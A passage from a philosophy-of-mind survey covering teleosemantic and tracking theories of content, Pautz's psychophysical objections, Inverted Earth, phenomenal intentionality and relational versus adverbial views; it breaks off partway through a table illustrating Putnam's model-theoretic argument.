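Papineau has instead argued that the common judgement may be right but does not matter, because teleosemantics is a claim about what content is in the actual world, where there are no swamp people. Schulte objects that this conflicts with the aim of reducing content to facts about selection. If a state could have content without a history of selection, then having content is not simply having that history. Papineau later says that the states of the brain in interstellar space would represent nothing, which fits better with the position of Millikan and Neander.

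Shea accepts that the swamp person's states have no content at first but thinks they soon acquire it. He imagines two macaques that lightning produces by chance. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. In Shea's view, nothing yet makes one of them right and the other wrong. Once the first macaque has eaten some grapes, its way of reaching has helped keep it alive and has been reinforced by learning, so its states begin to have content. Shea says this is easier to accept than standard teleosemantics, on which the macaque's states would never have content. That criticism does not seem to apply to Papineau, who also counts learning as selection. And even on Shea's view, the first macaque does not represent the grape correctly when it first reaches for it, though most people think it does.

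Bence Nanay avoids the problem by leaving out history. On his theory, a trait has a function if performing it *would* help the organism to survive and reproduce, so the swamp person's eyes have functions from the start. Shea objects that too many things would help in some circumstances. He also argues that why an animal acts as it does now can be explained by the good such actions did in the past, but not by the good the action would do in the future.

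### Whether content of this kind needs consciousness

None of these theories mentions what it is like to be in a state. Each lets us work out what the toad's state represents without asking whether the toad has experiences. Shea sets consciousness aside because he thinks much of the processing of representations happens without it. For example, a person walking along a busy street constantly adjusts her steps to the path and the people around her without being aware of how she does so.

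Mendelovici and Bourget argued in 2023 that such theories have made little progress in explaining intentionality. Piccinini replied later that year, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, that much intentionality is unconscious, so philosophers should explain that first and bring in consciousness only where they need it. He thinks the best approach treats intentional states as inner representations with suitable functional roles. He also cites recent work on how brains learn representations and recombine them, which could explain thoughts about things that do not exist.

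Mendelovici and Bourget asked for a reason to think that the proposed basis of intentionality is enough to produce it. Piccinini does not see this as a real problem, because whatever explains intentionality must be enough to produce it. In a comment on his post, Mendelovici agreed, but replied that this does not show that functions and inner representations explain intentionality. She distinguished the "easy" problem of explaining the representations that scientists posit from the "hard" problem of explaining what people notice when they see a blue cup or think that 2 + 2 = 4. States without consciousness may also be capable of error, but she and Bourget think that something can be capable of error without having the intentionality that people notice in their own experiences.

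Her answer to Piccinini is fair, since he assumes the connection she asks him to defend. But it does not count against teleosemantics as a theory of what makes a state true or false, because a state can have a truth condition with nothing before anyone's mind. She and Bourget also allow that the two kinds of representation could turn out to be the same. The toad experiments cannot settle this, because they show what makes toads snap, not whether anything looks any way to a toad.

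## Explaining appearance by what the senses track

Fred Dretske (1995) and Michael Tye (1995, 2000) proposed that the kind of content tracking theories assign to a toad's visual state also explains how things look to people. On their view, called tracking representationalism, the phenomenal character of an experience consists in what a sensory state represents, and the state represents this by tracking it. If the view is right, an experience as of a yellow ball is by its nature about external things, because yellow and round are properties of balls, and nobody could say what the experience is without mentioning them.

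Defenders of phenomenal intentionality usually use phenomenal character to explain content, whereas Dretske and Tye start from content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the two approaches are, strictly speaking, compatible. An experience could be about a ball because of its phenomenal character even if that character turned out to consist in tracking.

### From a yellow surface to a yellow look

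Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, explains the theory with the example of a tomato. For the ball, the steps are:

1. The ball's yellowness is a physical property of its surface, namely its reflectance, which is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength.
2. In good light, the surface causes a certain state in the visual system of anyone who looks at it, and that state has the function of tracking reflectances of this type.
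3. Because the state has this function, it represents yellow.
4. The state is also available to the systems that form beliefs and guide action.
5. Having an experience as of something yellow is just being in a state that meets these conditions.

In odd lighting, a white ball can cause the state whose function is to indicate yellow. The state keeps that function, so the ball looks yellow. The same explanation covers a hallucination with no ball. Dretske thinks the function comes from evolution. Tye at first relied on what a state would vary with under optimal conditions, but by 2012 he had adopted a historical theory like Dretske's.

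The fourth step adds a condition that separates conscious from unconscious tracking. Dretske had already used a similar condition to distinguish sensory states from a speedometer's readings. Tye requires that the state be "poised" to affect the subject's beliefs and desires. Chalmers calls representationalist theories impure if they add a condition of this kind to content.

Because this condition is the same for every colour, it cannot explain why a person's experiences of yellow and blue differ. On this theory, they differ only because one tracks yellow and the other tracks blue. So if blue looks more like purple than like green, the properties that the three experiences track should explain why.

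Pautz rejects the tracking theory but thinks there is a good argument for it. It seems arbitrary that a pattern of firing neurons should, by itself, produce an experience as of something round rather than something square. On this theory, the physical basis of the experience includes a link to round things, so it is less surprising that the experience involves roundness. Because the theory treats representing as a physical relation, it also explains why two people who were physically alike, both internally and in their surroundings and history, would represent the same properties.

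### Identical brains with different experiences

The theory implies that two people with identical brains could have different experiences, because their brain states could track different things. Philosophers call this phenomenal externalism. The swamp person has no evolutionary history, so on Dretske's theory nothing looks yellow to it, even when it faces a yellow ball with its eyes open. A brain that formed by chance in space would have no such experiences either. A brain removed from a human skull could still have them, since its states would keep the functions they inherited.

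Dretske admitted that experience seems obviously to depend only on what is inside the subject, and Tye called it "deeply counterintuitive" to deny this. Dretske replied that theories that deny this offer the best physical explanation of consciousness, which may outweigh the intuition. He and Tye also noted that people make similar mistakes about other things. Whether something is a petrol gauge depends on what it is for, yet one might assume that any exact duplicate of a petrol gauge is also a petrol gauge. Pautz finds this comparison weak, because people give up the assumption about gauges after a moment's thought, while the intuition about experience persists.

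Pautz thinks Dretske and Tye conceded too much. Naive realism and the sense-datum theory both imply that experiences can differ because of what the perceiver is related to, not because of what she is like inside. When someone watches a balloon lose its shape, it is not obvious without scientific knowledge that the change in how it looks is a change inside her head. Pautz suspects philosophers find this obvious because they have known for most of their lives that experience depends on the brain.

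Jesse Prinz argues that every measurable change in experience comes with a measurable change in the nervous system. This correlation fits the tracking theory as well as it fits Prinz's view. When someone looks from a yellow ball to a blue one, her brain goes from a state that normally tracks yellow to one that normally tracks blue. Her experience therefore changes along with what her brain state normally tracks, as well as with the brain state itself.

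### A journey to Inverted Earth

Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, described a planet where everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart here. The sky is yellow and the grass is red. The inhabitants use colour words the other way round, so they call their yellow sky "blue". Scientists drug a man on Earth, put colour-inverting lenses in his eyes, change the pigments of his body and take him there. When he wakes up, the sky looks blue to him because the lenses cancel the difference between the planets. His neighbours also call it "blue", so he notices no change.

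Block thinks that after enough years the man's colour states come to represent the colours of his new home. His experience of the sky then represents yellow, though the sky looks to him just as the sky on Earth did. If so, phenomenal character can stay the same while content changes. The handout *Inverted earth* (2009) points out that the same content also occurs with two different phenomenal characters, which a representationalist cannot allow. Before the journey, a yellow ball looked yellow to the man, and his experience represented yellow. Now the yellow sky looks blue to him, but his experience again represents yellow.

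Bain (2007), in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, sorts accounts of such journeys into "Yes" and "No" views, according to whether they imply that the colour content of experience changes. A theory based on present causes is a "Yes" view. Bartlett explains in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* that the way the sky looks must then eventually change too. The man would end up with a yellow experience of the sky without ever noticing a change. One possible explanation, though hard to believe, is that his memories of the old sky change their content at the same time, so he has nothing to compare the new look with.

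On Dretske's theory, the content does not change, because a few decades on another planet do not alter what human eyes and brains evolved to do. The traveller's state still has the function of tracking blue, so the sky still looks blue to him, and he is wrong about its colour. Tye reached a similar result by appealing to optimal conditions, which inverting lenses disrupt. These replies seem adequate for the traveller. Dretske and Tye agree with Block about how the sky looks and deny only that the content changes, and it is reasonable to say that a man with inverting lenses in his eyes misperceives colours.

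In 1998, Block imagined a swamp person making the same journey. It has no evolutionary history to keep the content of its experiences fixed. On Dretske's theory, it never had colour experiences. A theorist who says it does have them, because of its present causal links to its surroundings, must also say that they change without its noticing.

The natives of Inverted Earth are an even harder case for Dretske. In a version that Pautz describes, a species just like ours evolved there under strange light, which makes yellow surfaces send "blue" light to the eye. A native looking at the yellow sky is in exactly the same internal state as a person on Earth looking at a blue one, but in the native this state evolved to track yellow. Dretske has to say that the sky looks a different color to each of them, and he cannot explain this by saying that one of them is wrong.

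### Hues, odours and sounds

Pautz (2014) argues in *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism* that the real trouble for the theory comes from neuroscience and from psychophysics, which studies how experience varies with physical stimuli. In his view, how alike two things seem depends much more closely on how alike the brain's responses to them are than on how alike the things are. He thinks that controversial intuitions about brains in vats and inverted colours cannot refute the theory.

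Pautz's first example in *Experiences Are Representations* (2016) uses purple grapes, a blue ball and a green leaf. Between 400 and 700 nanometres, the ball's reflectance is no closer to the grapes' than to the leaf's, and may be closer to the leaf's. Yet blue looks much more like purple than like green. Pautz contrasts this with work by Brouwer and Heeger (2013) on V4, an area of the visual cortex. They report that similar colours evoke similar patterns of activity there, so one can arrange the patterns in a space where distance corresponds to how different the colours look.

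Odours are another example. R-limonene is chemically more like R-carvone than like citral, but R-limonene and citral both smell of citrus, while R-carvone smells of mint. Howard and colleagues (2009) used functional MRI to record patterns of activity in the posterior piriform cortex, which processes smells, and compared them with people's ratings of odour quality. The more alike two patterns were, the more alike the odours seemed. The pattern for R-limonene was closer to the pattern for citral than to the pattern for R-carvone, in line with the ratings rather than the chemistry.

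Speech provides an example with a sharp boundary. Voice onset time is the delay between when the lips open and when the vocal folds start to vibrate. Experimenters vary it smoothly from 0 to about 80 milliseconds and record how often listeners hear "da". At about 30 milliseconds, listeners switch to hearing "ta", although nothing in the sound changes abruptly. Pautz reports that the brain's response does change abruptly. This case is weaker than the odour example, because listeners are sorting sounds into two categories, and the jump might be partly in their judgement.

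The loudness of a simple tone roughly doubles whenever its intensity increases tenfold. If L is loudness and I is intensity, L is roughly proportional to I^0.3, since 10^0.3 is about 2. A tone with 1,000 times the intensity sounds only about 8 times as loud. According to standard models, loudness has a much simpler relation to the total neural activity that a sound produces. Pautz makes a similar case for pain. The intensity of pain rises linearly with the firing rates of the neurons involved, but those rates have a complicated relation to the size, strength and duration of the stimulus.

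*Phenomenal Character, Representational Content, and the Internal Correlation of Experience* (2015) also uses such correlations to argue that tracking cannot fully explain phenomenal character. If the experiences of the grapes, ball and leaf differed only in the reflectances they tracked, we would have no reason to expect the similarities among them to match similarities in brain activity so closely.

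### More complex properties, and a twin with different wiring

A tracking theorist can reply that Pautz has chosen the wrong external properties. How similar two reflectances are depends on how one compares them. Someone could group surfaces by how strongly the light from them would stimulate each of the eye's three types of cone, and by the differences between these responses. Blue and purple surfaces might then share a property that green ones lack. This property would be complicated, but surfaces really would have it. Similarly, a sound whose intensity is I also has the property measured by I^0.3, and that property does double when the loudness doubles.

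This reply works too easily for loudness. Anything that tracks a sound's intensity, I, also tracks I^0.3 and I^0.5, because each of these quantities determines the others. Tracking therefore gives no reason to choose the scale on which the louder tone counts as twice the quieter one. That scale stands out because the human nervous system responds in proportion to it.

Pautz gives a more general answer by imagining that you have a twin from a species with the same eyes as yours but different neural wiring behind them. Your V4 response to the blue ball resembles your response to the grapes, while his resembles his response to the leaf, and he sorts the ball with the leaf. Both of you nevertheless track the same property of the ball, much as a mercury thermometer and an electrical one can detect the same temperature by different means. The theory therefore implies that the ball looks the same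 to both of you, however complex that property is. Pautz thinks it is far more likely to look bluish to you and greenish to him.

The blog post *Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)* objects that this refutes, at most, theories on which a state's content depends only on what causes it. On other theories, such as Millikan's, content also depends on what the state makes the subject do, and your twin does sort the ball differently. But adding behaviour does not guarantee the right result. Dalbey and Saad (2022), in *Internal constraints for phenomenal externalists*, imagine a species that lives among nutritious and poisonous fruits of two very similar shades of greenish blue. Selection could favour very different brain states for the two shades, since this would make the fruits easier to tell apart. The states would then have the function of tracking two nearly identical colours, although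 the fruits would presumably look very different.

Shape may be an exception. An animal that treated round things as triangular would probably not survive to breed, so states that evolved to track roundness are likely to suit round things in other ways too. Pautz's evidence is therefore less of a problem for the theory's account of the ball's roundness than for its account of the ball's yellow.

The argument about the twin also assumes that similar brain states would go with similar experiences even in a species that evolved differently, which no experiment has tested. *In Defense of the Armchair* argues that empirical arguments against naive realism depend on philosophical premises that naive realists already reject, and a tracking theorist could say the same of this argument. But she would then have to treat it as luck that brain and experience match so well in humans. Pautz compares this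 to finding that people with similar names, such as Ned and Fred, always looked alike. This is a considerable problem for the tracking theory, though it does not refute it.

### Letting the brain choose the shade

Dalbey and Saad accept Pautz's evidence but keep part of the tracking theory. Their proposal uses the distinction between a general property, such as being coloured, and the specific forms it can take, such as being a certain shade of blue. Philosophers call these a determinable and its determinates. On their theory, someone has an experience as of F if and only if she is in a state x that plays the functional role required for consciousness and meets two conditions:

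1. x tracks a general property D, of which F is a specific form.
2. Of all the specific forms of D, F is the one whose structure most closely matches the internal structure of x.

They suggest several ways to define structure. In one, a colour's structure is its position among all the colours arranged by similarity, and a brain state's structure is its position in a similar arrangement of brain states.

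Dalbey and Saad illustrate their theory with two characters adapted from Pautz. Maxwell sees an orange paint chip, which looks to him like a mixture of red and yellow. Mabel belongs to a species with the same receptors but different wiring, and the orange chip puts her in the state that Maxwell is in when he sees red. She says the chip has a single, unmixed colour. A simple tracking theory implies that it still looks orange to her. On their theory, her state tracks only the property of having a colour, and the state's structure then determines that the colour it represents is red, so the chip looks red to her.

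The structure-matching theory also covers colours and sounds that the senses have had no opportunity to track. In some experiments, people report seeing reddish greens and bluish yellows, which nothing can be, when an image is held in place on the retina. Other research suggests that people can hear sounds of up to 100 kilohertz through the bones around the ear, although the normal limit is about 20 kilohertz. A simple tracking theory has trouble explaining how people could represent these colours and sounds. On the structure-matching theory, a state needs to track only the general property, and the state's structure can determine which specific form it represents, even if the person has never encountered that form.

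A related problem concerns experiences that nobody seems able to have. Pautz thinks, for example, that it is impossible to see that a surface is round unless the surface or its background appears to have some colour, even if only black, white or grey. Yet a visual system could track roundness alone, so tracking does not explain why such an experience would be impossible. He adds that every other theory of experience faces a similar problem.

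Dalbey and Saad expect experiences to be wrong about specific shades quite often, since nothing makes the brain select the shade that is really there. They see this as an advantage because people with normal sight disagree about whether a given chip is pure blue or slightly greenish, and the theory allows that many of them are mistaken. These disagreements vary systematically with age, race and sex. The theory remains externalist, so a brain that formed by chance in space would have no colour experiences. Its main weakness is that it depends so heavily on matching. If almost any state can match almost any colour, the second condition doesn't narrow down which colour is represented, and if two colours match equally well, the theory needs a further rule to choose between them.

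### Colours that nothing has

Others conclude that the yellow people see is not in the world. In 2006, Chalmers imagined a Garden of Eden in which things had colours exactly as they appear to have them. An Edenic yellow would be a simple quality spread over the surface of the ball, with no hidden nature. In the actual world, the surface has only physical properties, such as reflectance. Chalmers thinks colour experience still attributes Edenic colours to things, although nothing has them. Pautz holds a similar view and calls the colours "projected".

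This view fits the evidence about similarity well. Edenic blue can be more like Edenic purple than like Edenic green, whatever the reflectances of balls, grapes and leaves. But it implies that no colour experience is strictly correct, not even the experience of the yellow ball in good light. Chalmers softens this by allowing a weaker kind of accuracy, which the experience has if the ball has the property that normally causes such experiences. The mistakes would also do little harm, since someone who always sees ripe lemons as having the same colour can find them whether or not the lemons really have that colour.

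Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, calls errors of this kind reliable misrepresentation. Nothing has ever been Edenic yellow, so it raises the same difficulty for tracking theories as her example of intrinsic weight. Dalbey and Saad's theory does not help, because if nothing has any Edenic colour, the brain cannot track the general property of being Edenically coloured either. Pautz avoids the difficulty because he does not think that representing something in experience is a physical relation such as tracking.

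Marc Artiga defended teleosemantics against Mendelovici in 2013. He agreed that the theory cannot account for the cases she has in mind but denied that this is a problem. His reply suits someone who thinks the ball really is yellow, but it is of little use to anyone who accepts Edenic colours, because on that view people make this kind of mistake whenever they see a colour.

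## Content from phenomenal character: a relation or an aspect of experience

Tracking theories have trouble explaining how anyone could represent a colour that nothing has. The theory of phenomenal intentionality avoids this problem because it holds that an experience's phenomenal character, or what it is like to have the experience, is enough to give it a certain content. Anyone whose experience is just like that of seeing a yellow ball represents something yellow and round, whatever her history or surroundings.

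### How much content comes from consciousness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of the idea:

- Weak: phenomenal character alone gives some intentional states their content.
- Moderate: every intentional state either gets its content in this way or gets it at least partly from states that do.
- Strong: every intentional state gets its content in this way.

Dretske and Tye can accept the weak version, because they think an experience's phenomenal character is itself a kind of representing. Most defenders of the theory, including Horgan and Tienson, hold the moderate version. Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, and Mendelovici defend the strong version, which makes it hard to explain how someone asleep can believe that grass is green. All three versions concern only actual states, so they allow for possible creatures that represent things without being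 conscious.

Defenders also disagree about how character and content are connected. On the identity view, having the character of a yellow-ball experience and representing a yellow ball are the same state. On the grounding view, they are two states, and the person represents a yellow ball because of what her experience is like. Grounding runs in only one direction, so the character must be more basic than the content and cannot already be intentional. A grounding theorist therefore has to describe the yellow look without mentioning a yellow thing that seems to have it. This is hard if Harman is right that when we introspect, we find only features of the things we see. The identity view avoids this difficulty but may explain less. When we identify water with H₂O, the chemical description is more fundamental, but an identity theorist need not think that either description of an experience is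 more fundamental.

In *Rethinking Phenomenal Intentionality*, Stratman (2022) suggests instead that character and content are parts of a single mental event. One of his reasons is that experiences unfold over time, whereas states and properties do not. But one part of an event can often occur without the others, so he needs to explain why the character never occurs without the content.

Kriegel (2007), in *Intentional Inexistence and Phenomenal Intentionality*, supports the claim that phenomenal character is enough for content with an imaginary machine that can swap the colours someone experiences by rewiring her visual system. She watches pictures of red apples on a monitor. Partway through each trial, the operator either replaces the red apple with a green one or leaves the picture alone and swaps her colour experiences. She cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart, because it always seems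 to her that something on the monitor has changed. Kriegel concludes that her experience is by its nature directed at the world. But Papineau could accept this result and say that a change in her mental paint inclines her to believe that the picture has changed. The example shows how naturally people take a change in experience for a change in the world, which both Kriegel and Papineau have to explain.

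### Three claims about a ball that is not there

Suppose someone hallucinates a yellow ball on an empty lawn. Kriegel points out that three plausible claims cannot all be true:

1. People can represent things that do not exist.
2. Nobody can stand in a relation to something that does not exist.
3. Representing something consists, at least partly, in standing in a relation to it.

If the first claim is true, she can represent the ball. If the third is also true, she must be related to it, which the second rules out.

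In *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) examine the options in a dialogue between invented characters. Concretus thinks that intentional states are relations to ordinary objects, so he is tempted to give up the first claim and say that hallucinations have no content. Abstractus replies that hallucinating a full beer bottle differs from hallucinating an octopus wrapped around one's arm, and that the difference is in what one represents. Concretus then suggests that hallucinations have a different kind of content. Abstractus thinks this is ad hoc, because a thought leads to the same inferences and actions whether or not its object exists. Kriegel adds that saying the hallucinator only *seems* to represent a ball would not help, because the same three claims would raise the same problem for seeming to represent.

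To reject the second claim, someone might say that lions are smaller than dragons even though dragons don't exist. Kriegel takes this to mean that lions would be smaller than dragons if there were any. But the person hallucinating a ball represents one now, not merely in a situation where there is one. Representing would then be the only relation that could hold when one of the things it relates doesn't exist, and Kriegel sees no independent reason to accept this exception.

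Kriegel gives up the third claim. Pautz, Jeff Speaks and Bourget, in *Relational vs Adverbial Conceptions of Phenomenal Intentionality*, hold that the hallucinator is related to something that exists, such as the property of being a yellow ball. Kriegel counts this as giving up the first claim, because the hallucinator would be representing an existing abstract thing instead of a non-existent ball. But a relationalist can say that she does represent a ball, and that doing so consists in being related to this property. The third claim, rather than the first, is then false as it stands, because representing a ball requires a relation to something, but not to a ball.

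### Related to yellow, with nothing yellow around

Bourget argues from introspection that experience is relational. He cannot say what an experience of a ball is like without using words such as "ball" and the name of its colour, and these words stand for properties of external things. His description would fit the experience whatever caused it, so he is not describing its usual cause. He therefore thinks the properties themselves must be constituents of the experience. Pautz relies on a similar thought when he claims that "round" belongs in the definition of seeing an orange.

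One might object that when we introspect, we seem to find an actual ball, and in a hallucination there isn't one. Bourget answers with a distinction from the study of language. If someone is kicking a yellow ball, there is a ball that she is kicking. If she has ordered a yellow ball, there may be no ball that she has ordered, because the shop may have none. He thinks "I am experiencing a yellow ball" is like the sentence about ordering, so it can be true even when there is no ball.

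Bourget also argues from the way people reason about experience. Suppose a device makes you experience everything he experiences. If he experiences a red ball, then you do too, and you can see that this follows without knowing what a red ball is. This suggests that "a red ball" names something that the sentence relates him to. Mendelovici replies that people would talk like this even if experience were not a relation, because it saves them from inventing separate words for experiences. Bourget doubts that her view can explain how people come to talk about external things. Grammar seems to be weak evidence here. Kriegel can rephrase "you perceive red" as "you perceive redly", but he admits that this does not settle what perceiving is.

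The relational view is more persuasive on accuracy. Bourget takes the content of an experience to be a possible state of affairs, such as that something yellow and round lies ahead. The experience is accurate if this state of affairs obtains, which it does if something ahead is yellow and round. Seeing a ball and hallucinating one can then have the same content, which obtains only when there is a ball. Mentalicus, a third character in the dialogue, objects that it is a further claim that a proposition is true if it obtains. Mendelovici adds in a footnote that one can imagine entities just like propositions but without this link between obtaining and truth, and Bourget replies that he cannot. If a person has before her mind that a yellow ball lies ahead, and one does, it is hard to see what more she could need to be right.

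This view does not require any link to the environment either. An object with a mass of two kilograms stands in a relation to the number 2, but only because of what the object is like in itself. Bourget thinks facts about a person's brain could similarly determine which properties that person is related to. If so, the brain in a vat can represent yellow just as an ordinary person can.

### How a brain could be related to a property

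Philosophers disagree about whether a property can exist when nothing has it. Aristotelians hold that properties exist only in the things that have them, while Platonists hold that they exist outside space and time, whether or not anything has them. If nothing has the simple yellow that balls seem to have, a relationalist who holds that people are related to that yellow needs the Platonic view. A relationalist who thinks that a brain alone in an otherwise empty universe could have experiences like ours also needs it.

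Bourget thinks physicalists can keep the Aristotelian view by denying that the yellow people see is distinct from a physical property of surfaces. They can say it seems distinct only because of the special concepts people use to think about experience. Other relationalists have to accept Platonic properties, but Bourget thinks they need only those that creatures actually experience. Similarly, the theory that high-fiving is a relation between people covers merely possible high-fives without implying that all possible high-five partners exist.

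It remains unclear how a brain could be related to these properties. Abstractus claims an advantage over Concretus because abstract things, unlike distant objects, are not located somewhere else. Mentalicus points out that they are not located here either. Being taller than someone does not make one aware of that person, and it is mysterious why a relation to something outside space and time would. Abstractus compares representing a property with having it. On the Platonic view, a ball is round because of its relation to roundness, so at least one relation to abstract things makes a difference to the concrete world. Mentalicus replies that having a property may not be a relation, and if it is, it may be the only relation to abstract things that makes such a difference.

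Bourget answers that laws of nature might connect brain states with relations to properties, and that figuring in such laws would be enough for these relations to have effects. This would also answer Papineau's causal argument, but only for someone who accepts such laws. Bourget agrees that the relation is mysterious, but says that consciousness is mysterious on every view. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a full explanation from him alone. However, a philosopher who thinks that experiences are intrinsic states has to explain only how brains produce experiences, while Bourget also has to explain how those experiences relate people to things outside space and time.

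Kriegel also objects that dragons and parrots present themselves in thought as concrete things. Concretus similarly complains that when he wants a beer, he wants something he can drink, not a proposition. Abstractus answers that what Concretus wants is *that he have* a concrete beer. The proposition is abstract, but only a real beer would satisfy the desire. Bourget treats experience the same way. On his view, to represent a concrete ball is to be related to a property that only a concrete ball could have, such as being a ball at a certain place now. This seems a good answer, because a representation need not share the properties of what it represents.

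### Content as a feature of the experience

Kriegel extends the old adverbial theory from perception to conscious states in general. Someone who consciously thinks of Bigfoot thinks "Bigfoot-wise", and someone who hallucinates a yellow ball represents yellow-ball-wise. She need not be related to anything to do so. If there is a ball, she may also be related to it, but only because she already represents yellow-ball-wise.

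A new adverb does not explain what representing Bigfoot-wise is. Kriegel admits that the printed word "Bigfoot" has no feature of its own that could be its representing Bigfoot-wise, since the same marks could mean New York City in some future language. He thinks a mental image of Bigfoot does have such a feature, its phenomenal character. Words and unconscious states lack one, so he does not apply the adverbial theory to them and holds that they represent things only through their relations to conscious states. He thinks phenomenal character is not a relation, because a disembodied soul drifting through empty space could by luck have experiences just like ours, with nothing there to be related to. But a relationalist who accepts Platonic properties can reply that yellowness exists even if the space is empty.

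Mentalicus defends a similar theory, which he calls the Aspect View. He holds that the content of an experience is its phenomenal character, a property of the experience itself. People can therefore represent colours that nothing has, and an experience has its content wherever and whenever it occurs, which makes it easier to see how the content could affect what a person does. Kriegel adds that one can think of a parrot without thinking of either a blue-eyed or a brown-eyed one, although nobody can kick a parrot whose eyes have no particular colour. This difference is puzzling if thinking of a parrot is a relation to a parrot, but not if it is a way of thinking.

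Gottlob Frege objected to treating contents as features of individual minds, because two people could then never think the same thing. Mentalicus accepts that each person has her own contents, but says that two people can agree or disagree if their contents are of the same type. In 2009, Pitt proposed that the types themselves are the contents, a view he called intentional psychologism. Sacchi (2022), in *Is Psychologism Unavoidable in a Phenomenologically Adequate Account of Mental Content?*, asks whether this view escapes the classic objections. The view seems at least to allow for agreement, since two people can have states of the same type, just as they can have the same kind of headache.

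### In what sense an aspect is about anything

Abstractus looks for a "bluish-trianglish" aspect of his experience and finds only a blue triangle. Mentalicus says that Abstractus has found the aspect but failed to recognise it as a feature of his own mind. Papineau says much the same about mental paint. Bourget cannot make sense of this, because everything about the content of his experience seems non-mental when he attends to it. He does not know what would be left of that content if he thought of it as a feature of his mind. He compares this to being told that winter tyres are a kind of drink and trying to imagine the drink.

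Bourget may be asking for too much. Heat is the motion of molecules, even though people could not imagine it that way just by attending to how it feels. But scientists learned this from evidence about heat, whereas the main evidence for the Aspect View is that the relational theories have serious problems of their own.

Concretus has a simpler worry, which is that Mentalicus seems to be offering him a mental beer, just as Abstractus seemed to be offering him an abstract one. Mentalicus answers that the content is mental but that a real beer could still satisfy the desire. To explain how, he relies on Mendelovici's distinction between having something before one's mind and setting a condition for the world to meet. On the Aspect View, an experience has content in the first sense just by having its phenomenal character. Mentalicus thinks that an experience usually sets conditions only because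 the person accepts, perhaps without ever thinking about it, some standard for when her experiences are correct.

Loar's position is less demanding. He thinks that what an experience is like makes it *purport* to refer to something, and that external links determine whether it does refer and to what. On either account, the character of a yellow-ball experience does not by itself connect anyone with a ball or with the colour yellow. Papineau's view is close to this. He could accept that the experience has a yellowish aspect that seems to belong to something outside it, but deny that this counts as content.

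### Thinking as a kind of experience

Pitt applies the same approach to thought, which he holds has its own kind of phenomenal character, distinct from those of sensations, images and silently spoken words. On his view, particular contents are specific forms of this character, as scarlet is a specific form of red. Horgan and Tienson offer the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" as evidence that thought has such a character. The sentence can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The words sound the same in one's head either way, but understanding them seems different.

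Robert Wilson reported an experiment on himself in 2003. He had the thought that George Bush was president, and images and sounds from a televised speech came to mind. After a short break he had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctive. If he was right, thoughts with the same content can differ in phenomenal character. A grounding theorist can accept this, since different characters might ground one content. It is a bigger problem for Pitt, who identifies the content with the character. Pitt could say that Wilson overlooked something, since he thinks people can be wrong about their own experiences through haste or inattention. But then people who report a difference between the two readings of the sentence about relatives might also be wrong.

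Pitt and others also argue that only phenomenal character could make contents as precise as they seem to be. Causes and behaviour do not appear to settle whether someone is thinking of rabbits or of undetached parts of rabbits, yet the person herself seems to know. If *no* physical facts settle this and consciousness does, then consciousness is over and above the physical facts. Pitt recommends agnosticism about how experience is related to the brain, so he would do better to claim only that the facts tracking theories appeal to do not settle content. For the same reason, he does not try to explain how a brain comes to have thoughts with any content. He thinks people's knowledge of their own minds from the inside is more secure than the demand for such an explanation.

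### Whether this is intentionality at all

Sacchi (2021), in *Is so-called Phenomenal Intentionality Real Intentionality?*, argues that both the relational and the non-relational theories describe something other than intentionality. She thinks a state is intentional only if it could be about something that does not exist and it presents its object in a particular way, as Husserl's two thoughts each presented the Kaiser differently. In her view, phenomenal intentionality meets neither condition.

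The relational view might fail her first test because the property of being a yellow ball exists even when the person is hallucinating. If the hallucination is about that property, it is about something that exists. The second test is difficult because Kriegel himself accepts that conscious experiences with different contents are, strictly speaking, directed at different things. Two experiences could then never present the same thing in different ways.

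A relationalist can answer the first point by saying that the experience is about a ball, and that the property is only what the person is related to in representing one. An aspect theorist can reject the tests. Mendelovici defines intentionality as just what people notice in their own thoughts and experiences, so she can leave open whether it passes them. Sacchi mentions another possible reply, that a state counts as intentional if its content makes it accurate or inaccurate, whether or not it is about some object. This reply suits Bourget, who takes contents to be states of affairs that may or may not obtain. An aspect theorist can use it only if she can explain how a feature of an experience makes the experience right or wrong about a lawn.

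## How appearance could set conditions on the external world

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that what an experience is like fixes its content. Ott (2016), in *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Problem of Representation*, argues that they have not explained how this lets an experience represent anything outside the mind, or be right or wrong about something like a lawn. He wants to know what connects an experience with a certain character to the things or properties it is about. He does not ask for a physical explanation of consciousness.

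### Jane and the boulder

In Ott's example, Jane rests her hand on a mossy boulder near a waterfall. We can ask what makes her experience about anything at all, and what makes it about the boulder rather than the waterfall. Ott allows that phenomenal character might answer the first question. The second is harder, because most defenders of phenomenal intentionality cannot appeal to what caused Jane's experience or to her history.

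Ott concludes that appearance could set conditions on the external world only through an internal relation, one that holds only because of what each of two things is like in itself. Having more mass than something is an internal relation, but weighing more is not, because weight depends on location. The challenge is to name an internal relation between a boulder and what it is like to touch one.

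Someone might reply that how appearance sets conditions on the world needs no explanation. If it appears to Jane that a mossy boulder is under her hand, her experience is true if there is one there and false if not. Ott objects that this leaves false experiences without an object. If the boulder looks mossy but is bare, Jane seems to be wrong about *that boulder*. But if an experience connects with the world only by being true, her false experience connects with nothing, so there is no reason to say it is about the boulder. Ott also thinks that Jane's thought that the boulder is mossy can support her thought that it is probably damp only if the two thoughts have a part in common. That part needs its own connection to the boulder.

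Bourget can answer that the properties people experience are already constituents of their experiences. The challenge is more pressing for anyone who thinks, as Mendelovici does, that an experience is not a relation to anything.

### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument, published in the late 1970s, gives a reason to doubt that an appearance, however rich, would determine what it is about. The argument concerns sentences, but one can apply it to experiences too.

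Suppose the world contains only a yellow ball, a lemon and a round white plate. A language has a name for each of them and the two predicates "yellow" and "round". Now change what every expression refers to by putting the lemon in place of the ball, the plate in place of the lemon, and the ball in place of the plate:

| Expression | Usual reference | New reference |
|---|---|---|
| "the ball" | the ball | the lemon |
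| "the lemon" | the lemon | the plate |
| "the plate" | the plate | the ball |
| "yellow" | the ball and the lemon | the lemon and the plate |
| "round" | the ball and the plate | the lemon and the ball |

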